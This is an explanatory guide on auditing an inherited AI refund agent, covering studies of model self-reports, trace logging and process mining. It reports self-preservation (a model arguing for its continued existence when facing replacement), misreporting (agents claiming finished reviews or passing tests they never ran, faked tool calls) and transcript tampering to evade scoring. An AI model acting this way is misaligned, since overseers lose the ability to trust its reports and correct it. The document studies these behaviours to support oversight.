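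An agent also handles confidentiality differently from a colleague. A colleague who has signed a confidentiality agreement will usually say that there is something they can't discuss, and the company can release them from the agreement. If the refund agent's prompt includes an instruction to keep it secret, the agent may refuse to answer, give part of the text or deny having instructions at all. It has no good way to tell an owner from a customer who claims to be one. However, the owners have already recorded the full requests, so they don't need the agent to recite its prompt.

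Finally, a colleague who gives a false answer may lose trust or even a job, which is a reason to say "I'm not sure" but also a reason to hide a mistake. The agent doesn't face these consequences, and Blandfort and Pawar point out that a model's usual training doesn't reward it for keeping track of its own tendencies.

Self-interest may also bias an agent's answers. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4, in fictional test scenarios, argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and engaged in concerning behaviour when the scenario left it no other options. These scenarios were constructed to be extreme, and they are little evidence about a refund agent. Still, the shop's owners do plan to replace the model, and they lose nothing by leaving that plan out of their questions.

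One advantage of interviewing an agent is that the owners can ask it the same question thirty times from the same starting point, and no answer will depend on the one before.

### How well models predict their own behaviour

To test a model's self-knowledge, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often it behaved in a certain way in different situations, asked it to predict those rates, and compared its predictions with others that required no knowledge of that particular model.

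They used nine evaluations. Seven cover knowledge questions, giving up a correct answer when a user pushes back, picking a wrong answer because it earns more points, demographic bias in decisions such as loans, lying under pressure, using a forbidden tool under pressure, and blackmail or similar acts in staged scenarios. The other two use a simulated airline's customer-service agent and are closest to the refund agent. The model has a policy of about 1,300 words and tools that change reservations, and a simulated customer keeps demanding something the policy forbids. The software doesn't enforce the policy. One evaluation counts how often the agent makes a forbidden change, and the other counts how often it hands the customer to a person.

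The researchers ran twelve model entries from six developers between June and August 2026. Six were small or mid-size models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

Each evaluation consists of several conditions. For giving in to pushback, a condition is an exam subject, such as law or chemistry, and its rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject. If *yᵢ* is the measured rate in condition *i* and *ŷᵢ* the predicted one, the score is the Pearson correlation between the two across all conditions. It is +1 when the predictions rise in exact proportion to the measured rates and around 0 when they have no linear relation to them. A model that predicts the same rate everywhere scores zero. Blandfort and Pawar then averaged the scores over all pairs of model and evaluation:

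| Who predicts, and about whom | Information | Mean correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The same description | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| An outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4), about the model | The same rates | +0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test items | +0.24 |
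| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test items | +0.28 |
| The other models, each about itself, averaged | The exact test items | +0.35 |
| Nobody; the average of the other models' measured behaviour | None from the model | +0.53 |

Asking the model directly about its own behavior, as an owner naturally would, was almost useless. Showing it the exact items helped, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" with the same items worked about as well. The two results, +0.24 and +0.28, differ by less than the margin of error.

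This control suggests that models have picked up an idea of how AI assistants behave, probably from text about them, and repeat it when someone asks about "you". That explanation is likelier than modest self-knowledge, which +0.24 would suggest without the control. Nisbett and Wilson proposed something similar about people.

Part of the +0.35 could come from averaging many answers, which removes noise and would raise the correlation in any case. A fairer comparison tests whether each model's answers fit its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour. The correlation was +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour, a tiny difference.

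The failure is informative only if the models behave differently from one another, since otherwise there was nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar also estimated how much they differ. Measured rates are noisy, so even a perfect predictor's correlation with them would stay below +1, at some ceiling *c*. If *r* is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, then 1 − (*r*/*c*)² is the share of the measurable variation that other models' behaviour does not explain. This share was about 0.04 for knowledge questions, where models find the same subjects hard, and up to about 0.97 for the airline agent. We can therefore learn a good deal from the failure on the airline agent, but little from the failure on knowledge questions.

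On the airline agent's forbidden changes, self-report from a description scored +0.01, and self-prediction from the opening of each case scored +0.11. The generic question and the average of the other models' behaviour both scored −0.09. There were only seven conditions per model, and predicting from the opening of a long conversation is hard for anyone. But these results suggest that owners of this kind of agent can't rely on other models' behaviour to predict it either, and will have to measure their own agent's behaviour.

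The analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, did better than the small models with the same records (+0.28 against +0.19), a statistically reliable difference. If a model had private knowledge of itself, it should predict better from its own history than an outsider could. The small models also predicted no better from their own history than from another model's, a result that doesn't depend on whether Claude Sonnet 4 was a better reader. This suggests that the useful information is in the record and that the model adds no private knowledge to it.

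The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. Across the six evaluations in which a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate 15 percentage points lower on average than that of AI agents in general. When models could see the exact items, the gap was 9 points. Where a high rate is good, as with knowledge questions, they put their own rate higher. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is less secure than the main findings, but it agrees with their advance prediction that models would understate harmful behaviour.

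Several obvious ways to improve self-reports failed. Larger models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than smaller models' (a difference of +0.02), though the interval, from −0.12 to +0.17, does not rule out a modest improvement. A survey technique for embarrassing subjects, in which respondents say only how many items on a list apply to them, did not help. Training models on their own records taught them to make some narrow predictions about their behaviour, but it also changed that behaviour, so the trained models partly described how they had behaved before training.

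Testing a model on newly written scenarios that resembled the evaluation predicted its behaviour at only +0.14 on average. So observing an agent is not enough if the owners observe it in situations that differ from its real work.

The study has limits. All nine evaluations are public, the models used little reasoning, and some may have recognised that they were being tested. Several of the large models never misbehaved in some evaluations, so there was no misbehaviour to predict in those cases.

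### Self-descriptions of 25 models

Blandfort and Pawar compared situations within one model, while Contreras compared different models to see whether one that describes itself as cautious is in fact more cautious than others.

Earlier studies had mostly given models personality questionnaires designed for people, so a poor result might only mean that human traits don't fit models. Contreras therefore wrote 300 questions about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. He asked 25 models from 17 developers each question 30 times, in a new conversation each time. A statistical analysis grouped the answers into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. He then collected 2,500 responses from the same models to ordinary requests. He had 151 people rate a sample of 300 responses for the same traits, and three language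 models rate all 2,500.

The self-descriptions were very stable, and the questionnaire did very well on the usual internal checks, but the mean correlation with the human ratings was only 0.09 (interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the human ratings can't explain this, because correlations of 0.55 or more were still possible despite the noise. Only verbosity showed some agreement, with a correlation of 0.40, and even that is uncertain with 25 models. For guardedness, the trait on which human raters were most consistent, the correlation was −0.14. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

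On responsiveness, models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but only at 0.18 with people's ratings of the same models. The difference was barely significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive. Still, if an owner asks the refund agent about itself and has another language model check the answer, the two may agree because models share an idea of what a good assistant is, so a person should check at least some of the cases.

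### Where self-reports have been accurate

There are also experiments in which models described themselves correctly, and some of them are well controlled.

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) models on examples of risky or cautious choices. The models could then describe their new tendency, although no training example had named it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented 100 decision-makers, each facing one kind of choice, such as between two flats. Every option had five attributes, such as ceiling height or floor area, and each decision-maker had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. The decision-maker chose the option with the higher weighted sum of attribute values.

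The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing them the weights behind those choices. They then had the models make new choices and used those to calculate the weights the models were applying. In separate conversations, they asked the models to state the weights. The stated and calculated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the models could not have guessed the weights from common sense. Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75.

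Two other papers support this. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small adjustment to a model's weights was enough to make it describe its own behaviour, though only within the domain of the training.

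These results show that models can sometimes report what drives their choices. They are hard to apply to most inherited agents, because the models were reporting tendencies that researchers had just trained into them with many consistent examples, and most teams use models without further training. If the refund agent's developer had fine-tuned it on thousands of past decisions, it would be worth asking the agent how heavily it weighs an order's age or price.

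Blandfort and Pawar also suggest a way to reconcile the findings. A feature of a single response may be present in the computation that produces the response, so a model can learn to report it, but no single computation contains a rate across hundreds of cases. Nobody has confirmed their explanation, but it would mean that "how often do you skip the policy check?" is among the worst questions to ask an agent.

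Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested eleven models without first training a tendency into them. They asked the models about a specific action in a specific setting, such as how carefully they intended to play a certain card game, and compared the answers with what the models then did. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation averaged +0.40 over three tasks, similar to the link between people's intentions and actions. Answers to questions about broad personality traits did not predict what the models did.

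When the researchers put the question and the task in separate conversations, the correlation for honesty (here, stating confidence accurately) fell only from +0.67 to +0.53. The correlation for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with others' opinions, fell from +0.47 to −0.07. Only two of the eleven models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a positive correlation overall.

Kocielnik and colleagues found that models' statements about sycophancy stayed fairly stable between conversations, but their behaviour did not. Models tended to adopt a policy when the conversation included a question about it. So if an owner asks the refund agent whether it checks the policy and then gives it a claim in the same session, the question may cause the agent to check. Giving the models character descriptions, as many system prompts do, made their self-reports more consistent but did not strengthen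 the link between those reports and behaviour.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute asked five models which of 72 entities they preferred and, in separate queries, which of two entities a user should donate to. The rankings from the two sets of answers had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they liked less. The effect on task performance was less consistent. On reading questions where a correct answer would earn money for one of the entities, two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one tended to do worse for them, and two showed no effect. On tasks that required several steps with tools, the researchers found no effect.

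The donation result is evidence that a stated preference can carry over to a different request. But it is the easiest case, since "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. The link disappeared in the setting most like the refund agent's work. Consistent answers don't establish that a model will act on them either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between models' preferences and their behaviour, even though a ranking fitted to those preferences predicted 94.4% of the models' further choices between outcomes.

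### Interviews before a model's retirement

Anthropic interviews its models for a different purpose. In November 2025, it committed that when it retires a model, it will interview the model about its development, use and deployment, and keep the transcript with its own analysis. It takes particular care to document any preferences the model expresses about future models. Anthropic gave safety as one reason, because some models behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. It also wanted to take precautions in case models have morally relevant experiences, and to prepare for a time when models are more closely involved in people's lives. It did not commit to acting on the preferences.

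Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic acted on some of its interview answers, for instance by giving it a place to publish essays. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* calls the interviews an imperfect method, because the context, the model's confidence that the interaction is legitimate and its trust in the company can all bias the answers. The interviews record what a model says it wants, so they are not a precedent for a team to find out how often its agent breaks a rule by asking it.

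### What to ask the refund agent

The agent's most reliable answers are about text in its context, because the owners can check them immediately. They can ask it to quote every instruction about returning customers, then look for each quotation in the recorded request. They can also ask which tools it has and compare its list with the inventory. If the agent names a tool that isn't in the inventory, either the inventory is incomplete or the agent made the tool up, and the owners can find out which from the harness code. The agent can also point out conflicting instructions, which helps when the prompt is long. The owners need to check its claims about completed work against the traces.

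The owners can also get hypotheses easily by asking the agent. They can describe the refund process and ask how an AI agent with this prompt might go wrong. The answers predict behaviour about as well as answers to "what do you do wrong?" and are less flattering, so there is little reason to ask the personal question. They might include splitting a payment or giving in to an angry customer, and the owners can later probe for each one.

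The owners should put each of these questions to the whole agent in a fresh sandbox session, with its production prompt and tools. They shouldn't use those sessions to observe its ordinary work, for the reason Kocielnik and colleagues found. Concrete cases work better than general descriptions, and comparisons also help. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, asking a model in which of two situations it would be more likely to do something scored +0.22, while asking directly about the rate scored +0.04. They swapped the order of the two options in half the runs, since a model may favour the first. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) criticises questions that force a choice between two options, so it seems wise to allow "no difference" as an answer.

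Leading questions are worse with an agent than with most colleagues. "You do check the policy first, don't you?" will very likely get a yes. The owners should write several neutral wordings, run each many times and keep all the answers. They can discard answers that change with the wording. Consistent answers show that the self-description is stable, but Contreras's study shows that this can be poor evidence of what the agent does. A denial should not reassure the owners either, particularly if somebody has trained the model not to admit a behaviour.

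Suppose the owners ask the refund agent in 30 separate sessions how it decides on a claim, and every time it answers that it "always checks the policy". The prompt contains an instruction to check the policy, so the agent could be restating that instruction as a description of itself. Any model with the same prompt would probably give the same answer. The word "checks" is also unclear. The harness already puts extracts from the policy into each request, so "checks" might refer to reading those extracts, calling the policy search tool, or nothing in particular. "Always" is a claim about a rate across all cases, and models have been worst at predicting such rates.

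A comparative question is a little more informative. The owners describe two refund claims that differ only in whether the customer is new or has the "VIP" tag, and ask the agent which one it would be more likely to search the policy for. If it tends to name the new customer, they have a reason to look at returning customers' sessions first. In their notes, they record "always checks the policy" as an unconfirmed statement by the agent, and add that a session in which it pays a refund without first calling the policy search would refute it.

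## Recording what the agent does

To test the refund agent's claim that it "always checks the policy", the owners need traces that record every tool call. Most teams already keep logs, but these often lack a field needed to answer a particular question, and nobody can add it afterwards.

### What a usable trace contains

With a good trace, someone who wasn't there can work out what information the agent had, what it did and what came of it. One session of the refund agent might leave this record (all invented):

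| Item | Entry | Who writes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Refund form 8841, submitted at 14:02 | Harness |
| Prompt as sent | The full text of each request, with policy extracts and the customer's memory record | Harness |
| Model | The name requested and the dated version that answered | Harness, from the supplier's response |
| Tool calls | Payment tool: order 5519, 130 euros; result "accepted" | Harness |
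| Approval | None requested | The system in which staff approve refunds |
| Errors | Order search failed once; second attempt succeeded | Harness |
| Memory | Read the tag "VIP"; wrote "refund paid, item damaged" | Memory database |
| Outside effect | 130 euros left the shop's account at 14:03 | Payment provider |

The owners need to record the complete prompt for every session because the harness assembles a new one each time. The customer's memory record may have changed since March, so an export made today doesn't show whether the agent saw a "VIP" tag then. The owners also need the arguments and result of each tool call. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database query but omits its arguments and the data it returned, so an investigator can learn little more from it than that a query took place.

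It also helps to record what triggers each session. In the inventory, about 30 sessions a day had no matching refund form and no known trigger. Suppose the new traces show that the harness opens a second session whenever the payment provider takes more than 30 seconds to respond. That would explain the extra sessions, but it would also mean that a customer could be refunded twice, because the first payment may have gone through. The payment provider's records might then show two refunds of 130 euros for one order. Either the agent split a 260-euro claim to stay under the limit, or the harness repeated a 130-euro payment that it had logged as failed. You can tell which from the traces, because they contain the amount claimed and show whether the payments came from one session or two.

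### Who should write the record

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, classifies records by their origin. The harness emits some records as the agent runs, such as the entry for a payment call. A person or a model infers others afterwards, such as the judgement that the "VIP" tag led to the payment. The agent declares the rest, for instance by writing "policy checked" in its notes. Wang and colleagues consider these self-reports the weakest of the three kinds.

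The harness can record only what it sent and what it received, so the owners should also collect records from the systems that receive the agent's calls. For example, the payment provider's records show whether money left the account. These are easy to match to the harness's records if the harness attaches the session number to each payment. Records of approvals should come from the system in which the employee clicked "approve", because a tool argument that reads "approved by manager" is only text that the model generated.

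The owners should store the log where the agent cannot write to it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites an extreme case from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Some of the agents expected the scoring program to inspect their transcripts and tried ways to tamper with the transcripts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. A refund agent has little reason to tamper with its log, but removing its write access takes almost no effort.

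Some agents start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of a task. Coding tools store subagents' activity in different ways, and Smyth and colleagues had to collect those records and add them to the main transcript. Otherwise, they would have counted files as unread when only a subagent had read them.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does across several programs and machines. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extend the standard to agents by specifying the names and fields that recording software should use. The basic unit is a span, which records one operation's start, end and attributes. A trace is a group of related spans.

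The span for invoking an agent has these attributes, among others:

| When software records it | Attributes |
| --- | --- |
| Always | Type of operation; model provider |
| If available or applicable | The agent's name, ID and version; conversation ID; model requested; data source; type of error |
| Recommended | Model that responded; number of tokens; reason the model stopped; settings such as temperature |
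| Only if the team opts in | System instructions; messages to and from the model; tool definitions |

The default settings record that the refund agent ran, which model it used, and whether the operation ended in an error, but not what the customer wrote or what the prompt contained. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, and advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. These defaults are sensible for monitoring a service, but a team that wants to understand an agent has to turn on content recording.

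Recording the model requested separately from the model that responded helps the shop answer the inventory's question about which dated version the agent uses. In OpenTelemetry's example, "gpt-4-0613" responds to a request for "gpt-4".

Tool execution has its own span. The message history also includes tool calls. OpenTelemetry's sample history, for example, contains a weather query with its arguments and result. But the attributes for invoking an agent have no field for a person's approval or for the effect in an outside system, so the shop has to add those fields itself.

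In April 2026, these conventions had the status "Development", and OpenTelemetry asked makers of existing recording software not to switch to newer versions by default. Field names may still change. The owners should check the current status before they begin and note which version they use, since they will later compare these traces with those of the changed agent.

### What common tools leave out

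According to Nian and colleagues, existing tools often omit or barely represent errors, retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents. They describe an agent that tries to send an email, gets blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and sends it after a person approves the second attempt. If the trace contains only the sent email, nobody can tell whether the agent worked around a rule.

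Missing fields limit which rules the owners can check. Nian and colleagues allow three results for a check of a rule against a record: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. If a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, the record is always insufficient, however many sessions the team logs. For example, the 200-euro rule depends on the amount and the approval. A shop that logged the amounts of 100,000 refunds but not their approvals can list every refund above 200 euros but can't tell which ones broke the rule.

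A step missing from the trace is similarly hard to interpret, because either it didn't happen or the software didn't record it. Nian and colleagues suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase, but they consider the problem unsolved. The shop can compare the number of policy searches in its traces with the number in the search service's log. If the numbers match, a session whose trace shows no policy search probably didn't have one.

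Even a complete log doesn't show what caused a decision. It can show that the agent read the "VIP" tag and then paid, but not whether it would have refused without the tag. Wang and colleagues point out that finding this out requires rerunning the session without the tag or tracking how the information flowed, and that finer logging doesn't help. They recommend logging each step and putting the remaining effort into the ability to replay sessions. That seems right for the shop, and it is another reason to keep complete prompts and tool results, which a replay needs.

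Protection against later changes to the record is rarer still. Wang and colleagues found no mention of it in the descriptions of the tracing systems they compared, though the descriptions may have left it out. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels: no protection, a log that only accepts additions, a log in which each entry includes a code computed from the previous entry so that any alteration shows, and a log with digital signatures that outsiders can verify. A log that only accepts additions is probably enough for a team studying its own agent, but a shop that expects disputes with customers or its insurer may want signatures.

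Recording an agent's tool calls adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report that a program which checks every tool call and signs the record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. They were testing their own program, and the figure doesn't include storage or the work of reading the logs.

### The agent's report beside its log

Someone who reads only an agent's closing message, and not its trace, may miss some of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much of the work these messages contain. It used a public collection of 5,851 sessions, with 355,942 tool calls, in which developers worked with coding agents, mostly Claude Code. A language model split each closing message into claims. Simple rules then matched a claim to a log entry if both named the same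 file or command, and a language model tried to match the rest.

Their main measure, omission, is the share of the log that the report leaves out:

omission = 1 − (log entries that at least one claim refers to) / (all log entries)

On average, a report left out 90.6% of the agent's actions and mentioned about one in eleven. In a second test, the researchers gave a model only the report and had it list the types of action the report implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. They scored this list against the log on a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and the average was 0.20. They conclude that someone who reads only the report recovers about a fifth of the log.

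Both figures largely reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, and the procedure matches each claim to at most one action. Four claims can therefore cover no more than 7% of 59 actions, even if one of them is "I updated all twelve configuration files". The second score is also low for short reports, since a list of four correct actions, compared with a log of 59, scores 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or about 0.13. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report has to be shorter than the log. Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's work, so an incomplete report is weak evidence of a problem with the work.

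The false claims are more worrying than the omissions. One report included the claim "All tests pass," but the agent had never run the tests. The log of that session contained twelve actions that read files or ran commands, and every command was a text search through the test files.

The frequency of such claims is uncertain because the automatic judge failed its validation. When the researchers checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, they found that the log supported only 36% of the claims, while the judge had accepted 67%. Agreement was 0.185, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across the whole collection, the judge rated 35.3% of claims as unsupported, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich regard this figure as a lower bound and draw no conclusions from it. If the shop wants a language model to compare the refund agent's notes with its traces, it should first check a sample of the verdicts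 by hand. It doesn't need a model to verify "policy checked", since a short program can look for a policy search in the same session.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared reports with the plans that agents had stated beforehand. They defined divergence as the share of planned steps that do not appear in the log in the planned order. The more a session diverged from its plan, the more the report resembled the plan rather than the log, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Part of this follows from the definitions. If the log contains every planned step in order, it also contains any sequence of steps that the report shares with the plan, so the report can't be closer to the plan than to the log. In the sessions with the most divergence, the definitions allowed either result, and the typical report was closer to the plan. A note from the refund agent that lists "order found, policy checked,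 refund paid" may likewise repeat the procedure in its prompt.

Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents misreport how much they have done. They gave twelve models five review tasks, such as checking a billing service for security faults or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked each agent to describe how it had scoped its review. The files were small enough for every model to process, and the prompts did not pressure the agents to lie. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

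A program worked out from the transcripts which files each agent had opened. It used a lenient standard, counting a file as opened if even one line unique to that file had reached the model. A language model then classified the claims in each agent's report. It was given the count, so it didn't have to work out from a log what had happened.

In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In these runs, it claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time, didn't mention the unopened files 27.5% of the time and admitted to them 19.6% of the time. So about 80% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

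These rates don't carry over to a refund agent with four tools. Smyth and colleagues used large file collections and scattered the defects because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. But the experiment shows that current models misreport their work without any pressure to do so, even when the record of that work is in their context. The developers acknowledge the problem. Anthropic tests its models for false claims of completion, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours of GPT-5.6 in coding.

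Some evidence also comes from ordinary use. Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which the agent's behaviour departed from what the developer wanted. Smyth and colleagues report that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of these episodes, which is not the same as 22.58% of all sessions.

### Recorded reasoning

Some suppliers return the steps that a model writes out in reasoning mode. This text can be the quickest way to form a hypothesis. If the refund agent writes "returning customer, no policy check needed" before a payment, the owners can test whether it skips the policy check for returning customers.

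The agent's written reasoning is much weaker as evidence of what caused the decision. Wang and colleagues class it with the agent's other declarations. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a memory record it never mentions. The "VIP" tag may have affected the outcome even if the word doesn't appear in the reasoning.

Logs often contain little reasoning. Only 670 of the 5,851 coding sessions (11.5%) had any, and the median entry was 40 characters long, about the length of "Checking the order date against policy." Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich take this as a sign that the text was a summary of the model's reasoning.

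The owners should keep the agent's reasoning if they can get it and note whether the supplier returns the original or a summary. They should leave the reasoning out when they compare the old agent with the new one. A supplier can change how it summarises reasoning without any change in what the agent does, and a new model may reason in a different style but reach the same decisions.

### How long to observe, and which sessions to keep

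The owners should record for at least one full month, to include the month-end, and for longer if the business is seasonal. The refund agent probably works differently in January, when customers return Christmas presents and the yearly tax summary is due. Owners who start recording in October and must switch models by December can't record the old agent in January. The payment provider's records from last January can partly make up for this, since they show how much the agent paid and when, but they don't show what it read before deciding.

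If somebody changes the prompt or the supplier updates the model during this period, the traces before and after come from two different agents. The owners can separate them if they record the prompt and model versions with each session.

A sample may miss rare behaviour. The refund agent runs 410 sessions a day, or 12,300 in 30 days. Suppose each session has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of including a split payment. The complete record would contain about twelve such sessions, but a random tenth of it, or 1,230 sessions, would have about a 29% chance (0.999^1,230) of containing none.

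Storage costs or privacy may still make it necessary to keep only a sample of the records. Some recording software decides whether to keep an operation when it starts. The attributes that OpenTelemetry recommends having available at that point are the operation type, provider, requested model and server address, none of which shows whether a refund will go wrong. It is better to record everything for a few days and then decide what to keep.

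The shop might keep every session with an error, an approval or a payment close to 200 euros, plus a random tenth of the others. If 40 of the 410 daily sessions meet one of those conditions, it keeps those 40 and 37 others. More than half of the stored sessions are then unusual, compared with under 10% of all sessions. To estimate how often something happens, the owners have to count each of the 37 ordinary sessions ten times, so they need to record why they kept each stored session.

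### Protecting personal data

Refund traces contain names, addresses, bank details and order numbers, and customers sometimes mention an illness or a death in the family when they explain a return. Removing all of this would make the traces useless for some questions. For example, if the shop deletes the order numbers, nobody can see that two refunds of 130 euros belong to the same order.

The shop can instead replace each name and order number with a code computed using a secret key. The same order always gets the same code, so the payments remain linked. Anyone with the key can still identify the customer, so the shop should keep the key apart from the traces and give few people access to it. Personal details in free text are harder to replace because no program finds them all. The shop can store customers' messages separately, limit who can read them and delete them once the baseline is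 complete, while keeping amounts, times and tool names for longer.

Replacing details also changes the prompt, so a replay no longer matches the original session exactly. Usually this won't matter, but the owners couldn't use such traces to find out whether the agent treats customers with foreign-sounding names differently. They may need a small, well-protected set of complete sessions, or invented customers in a sandbox. Nian and colleagues concede that they haven't worked out how to reconcile detailed records with the principle of collecting as little personal data as possible.

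### Whether fuller logs make anyone answerable

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that logging can replace accountability. A company can let an agent act unsupervised and point to its log, leaving the people affected to find and prove errors when it is too late to prevent them. They examined 63 public papers, documents and guidelines on agents. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37, ways to recover from a wrong action in 2, and a way for people to contest such an action in 1. They chose sources with detailed technical information and could count only what was public, so companies may have recovery and contest procedures that they haven't published.

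More detailed logs also increase surveillance of employees. Shi and DiFranzo cite Chappidi and colleagues (2025), who warn that employees may resist record-keeping meant for accountability. The shop's traces would show which supervisor approves large refunds within four seconds, even though the owners set out to study the agent.

Nian and colleagues reply that cost and privacy are reasons to design records better, for example by recording selectively, blacking out details and encrypting the rest. They also argue that without records nobody can establish what an agent did or who was responsible. These arguments partly answer the worry about surveillance, but they don't show that anyone will act on the records, and Nian and colleagues don't claim they do. They treat good records as necessary for accountability and leave the judging to an auditor.

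The shop needs traces for the baseline anyway. But a trace helps a customer whose claim the agent wrongly refused only if someone at the shop has the authority to reverse the decision. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that affected people need to know which action concerned them, who is responsible and how to get it corrected. The shop could print a case number and a contact on every refusal. It could also record approvals by team instead of by person, and agree with staff beforehand not to use the traces to assess their work.

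## Reconstructing the workflow from the traces

The refund agent's launch diagram has three steps in a row: find the order, check the policy, decide. With complete traces, the owners can draw a diagram of what the agent does and compare it with the launch diagram. The simplest method comes from process mining, a field that reconstructs business processes from event logs. The owners turn each session into a sequence of labels, count how often each label directly follows another, and draw the counts as a graph.

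### From events to a graph

The owners first label each event by the kind of activity. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) labels a tool call with the tool's name. Other events are labelled with their action tag or command or, if they have neither, with the message's author and content type. For the refund agent, the labels might be "order lookup", "policy check", "refund", "refusal" and "handover to a person".

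Anything the labels leave out will be missing from the graph. If the owners label every payment "refund", the graph contains nothing about the 200-euro limit. Separate labels for payments above and below 200 euros would fix that. But if they put the order number into the label, every session becomes unique, and there are no repeated sequences to count.

Next come the counts. Let C(a, b) be the number of times, across all sessions, that label b comes immediately after label a. The directly-follows graph has one node for each label, plus a start node, and an arrow from a to b wherever C(a, b) is above zero. The share of cases in which b follows a is

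P(b | a) = C(a, b) / Σₓ C(a, x)

where the sum runs over all labels x. Suppose the owners do this for 1,000 sessions of the refund agent (all invented):

| After | The agent's next step | Sessions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order lookup | Policy check | 900 | 90.0% |
| Order lookup | Refund | 60 | 6.0% |
| Order lookup | Handover to a person | 40 | 4.0% |
| Policy check | Refund | 600 | 66.7% |
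| Policy check | Refusal | 220 | 24.4% |
| Policy check | Handover to a person | 80 | 8.9% |

The agent paid a refund in 660 sessions, and in 60 of them (9.1%) it went straight from the order lookup to the payment. An arrow covers only two neighbouring steps, so these sessions could include some where the agent checked the policy, looked up the order again and then paid. The owners therefore read all 60 and found no policy search in any of them, so the agent's statement that it "always checks the policy" is false. All 60 customers have the "VIP" tag.

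### Testing the graph on other sessions

A graph with an arrow for every observed pair always fits the sessions it came from, so the owners should build it from, say, 800 sessions and test it on the other 200. The test follows each held-out session through the graph, label by label. If the session has T labels and the graph has a matching arrow for k of them, its replay fitness is

fit = k / T

and the fitness of the whole graph is the average over all held-out sessions. For example, a session might consist of a refund form, an order lookup, a policy check, a refund and an email. If the graph has no arrow from "refund" to "email", it matches four of the five labels and the fitness is 0.8.

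High fitness is easy to get, since a graph with a single node that allows any activity at any time scores 1 on every session. The owners should therefore also shuffle the steps of real sessions and check that the graph rejects the result. The graphs that Cho and colleagues built rejected at least 99.9% of shuffled sessions in the datasets they tested.

Missing steps are harder to catch. When the researchers deleted single steps from customer-service sessions, the graphs rejected only 61% to 80% of the altered sessions. The problem is worse for the refund agent, because its graph already has an arrow from the order lookup to the refund, so future sessions that skip the policy check will still fit. Replay only detects departures from past behaviour, so it can't reveal a fault that was already there when the owners started recording.

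### Results on twelve datasets

Cho and colleagues built these graphs for twelve public datasets, each containing 184 to 8,337 sessions in which agents wrote code, browsed the web, operated computers and phones, or served customers. The graphs had 7 to 43 nodes and a fitness of at least 0.997 on held-out sessions. Each graph took at most about a tenth of a second to build.

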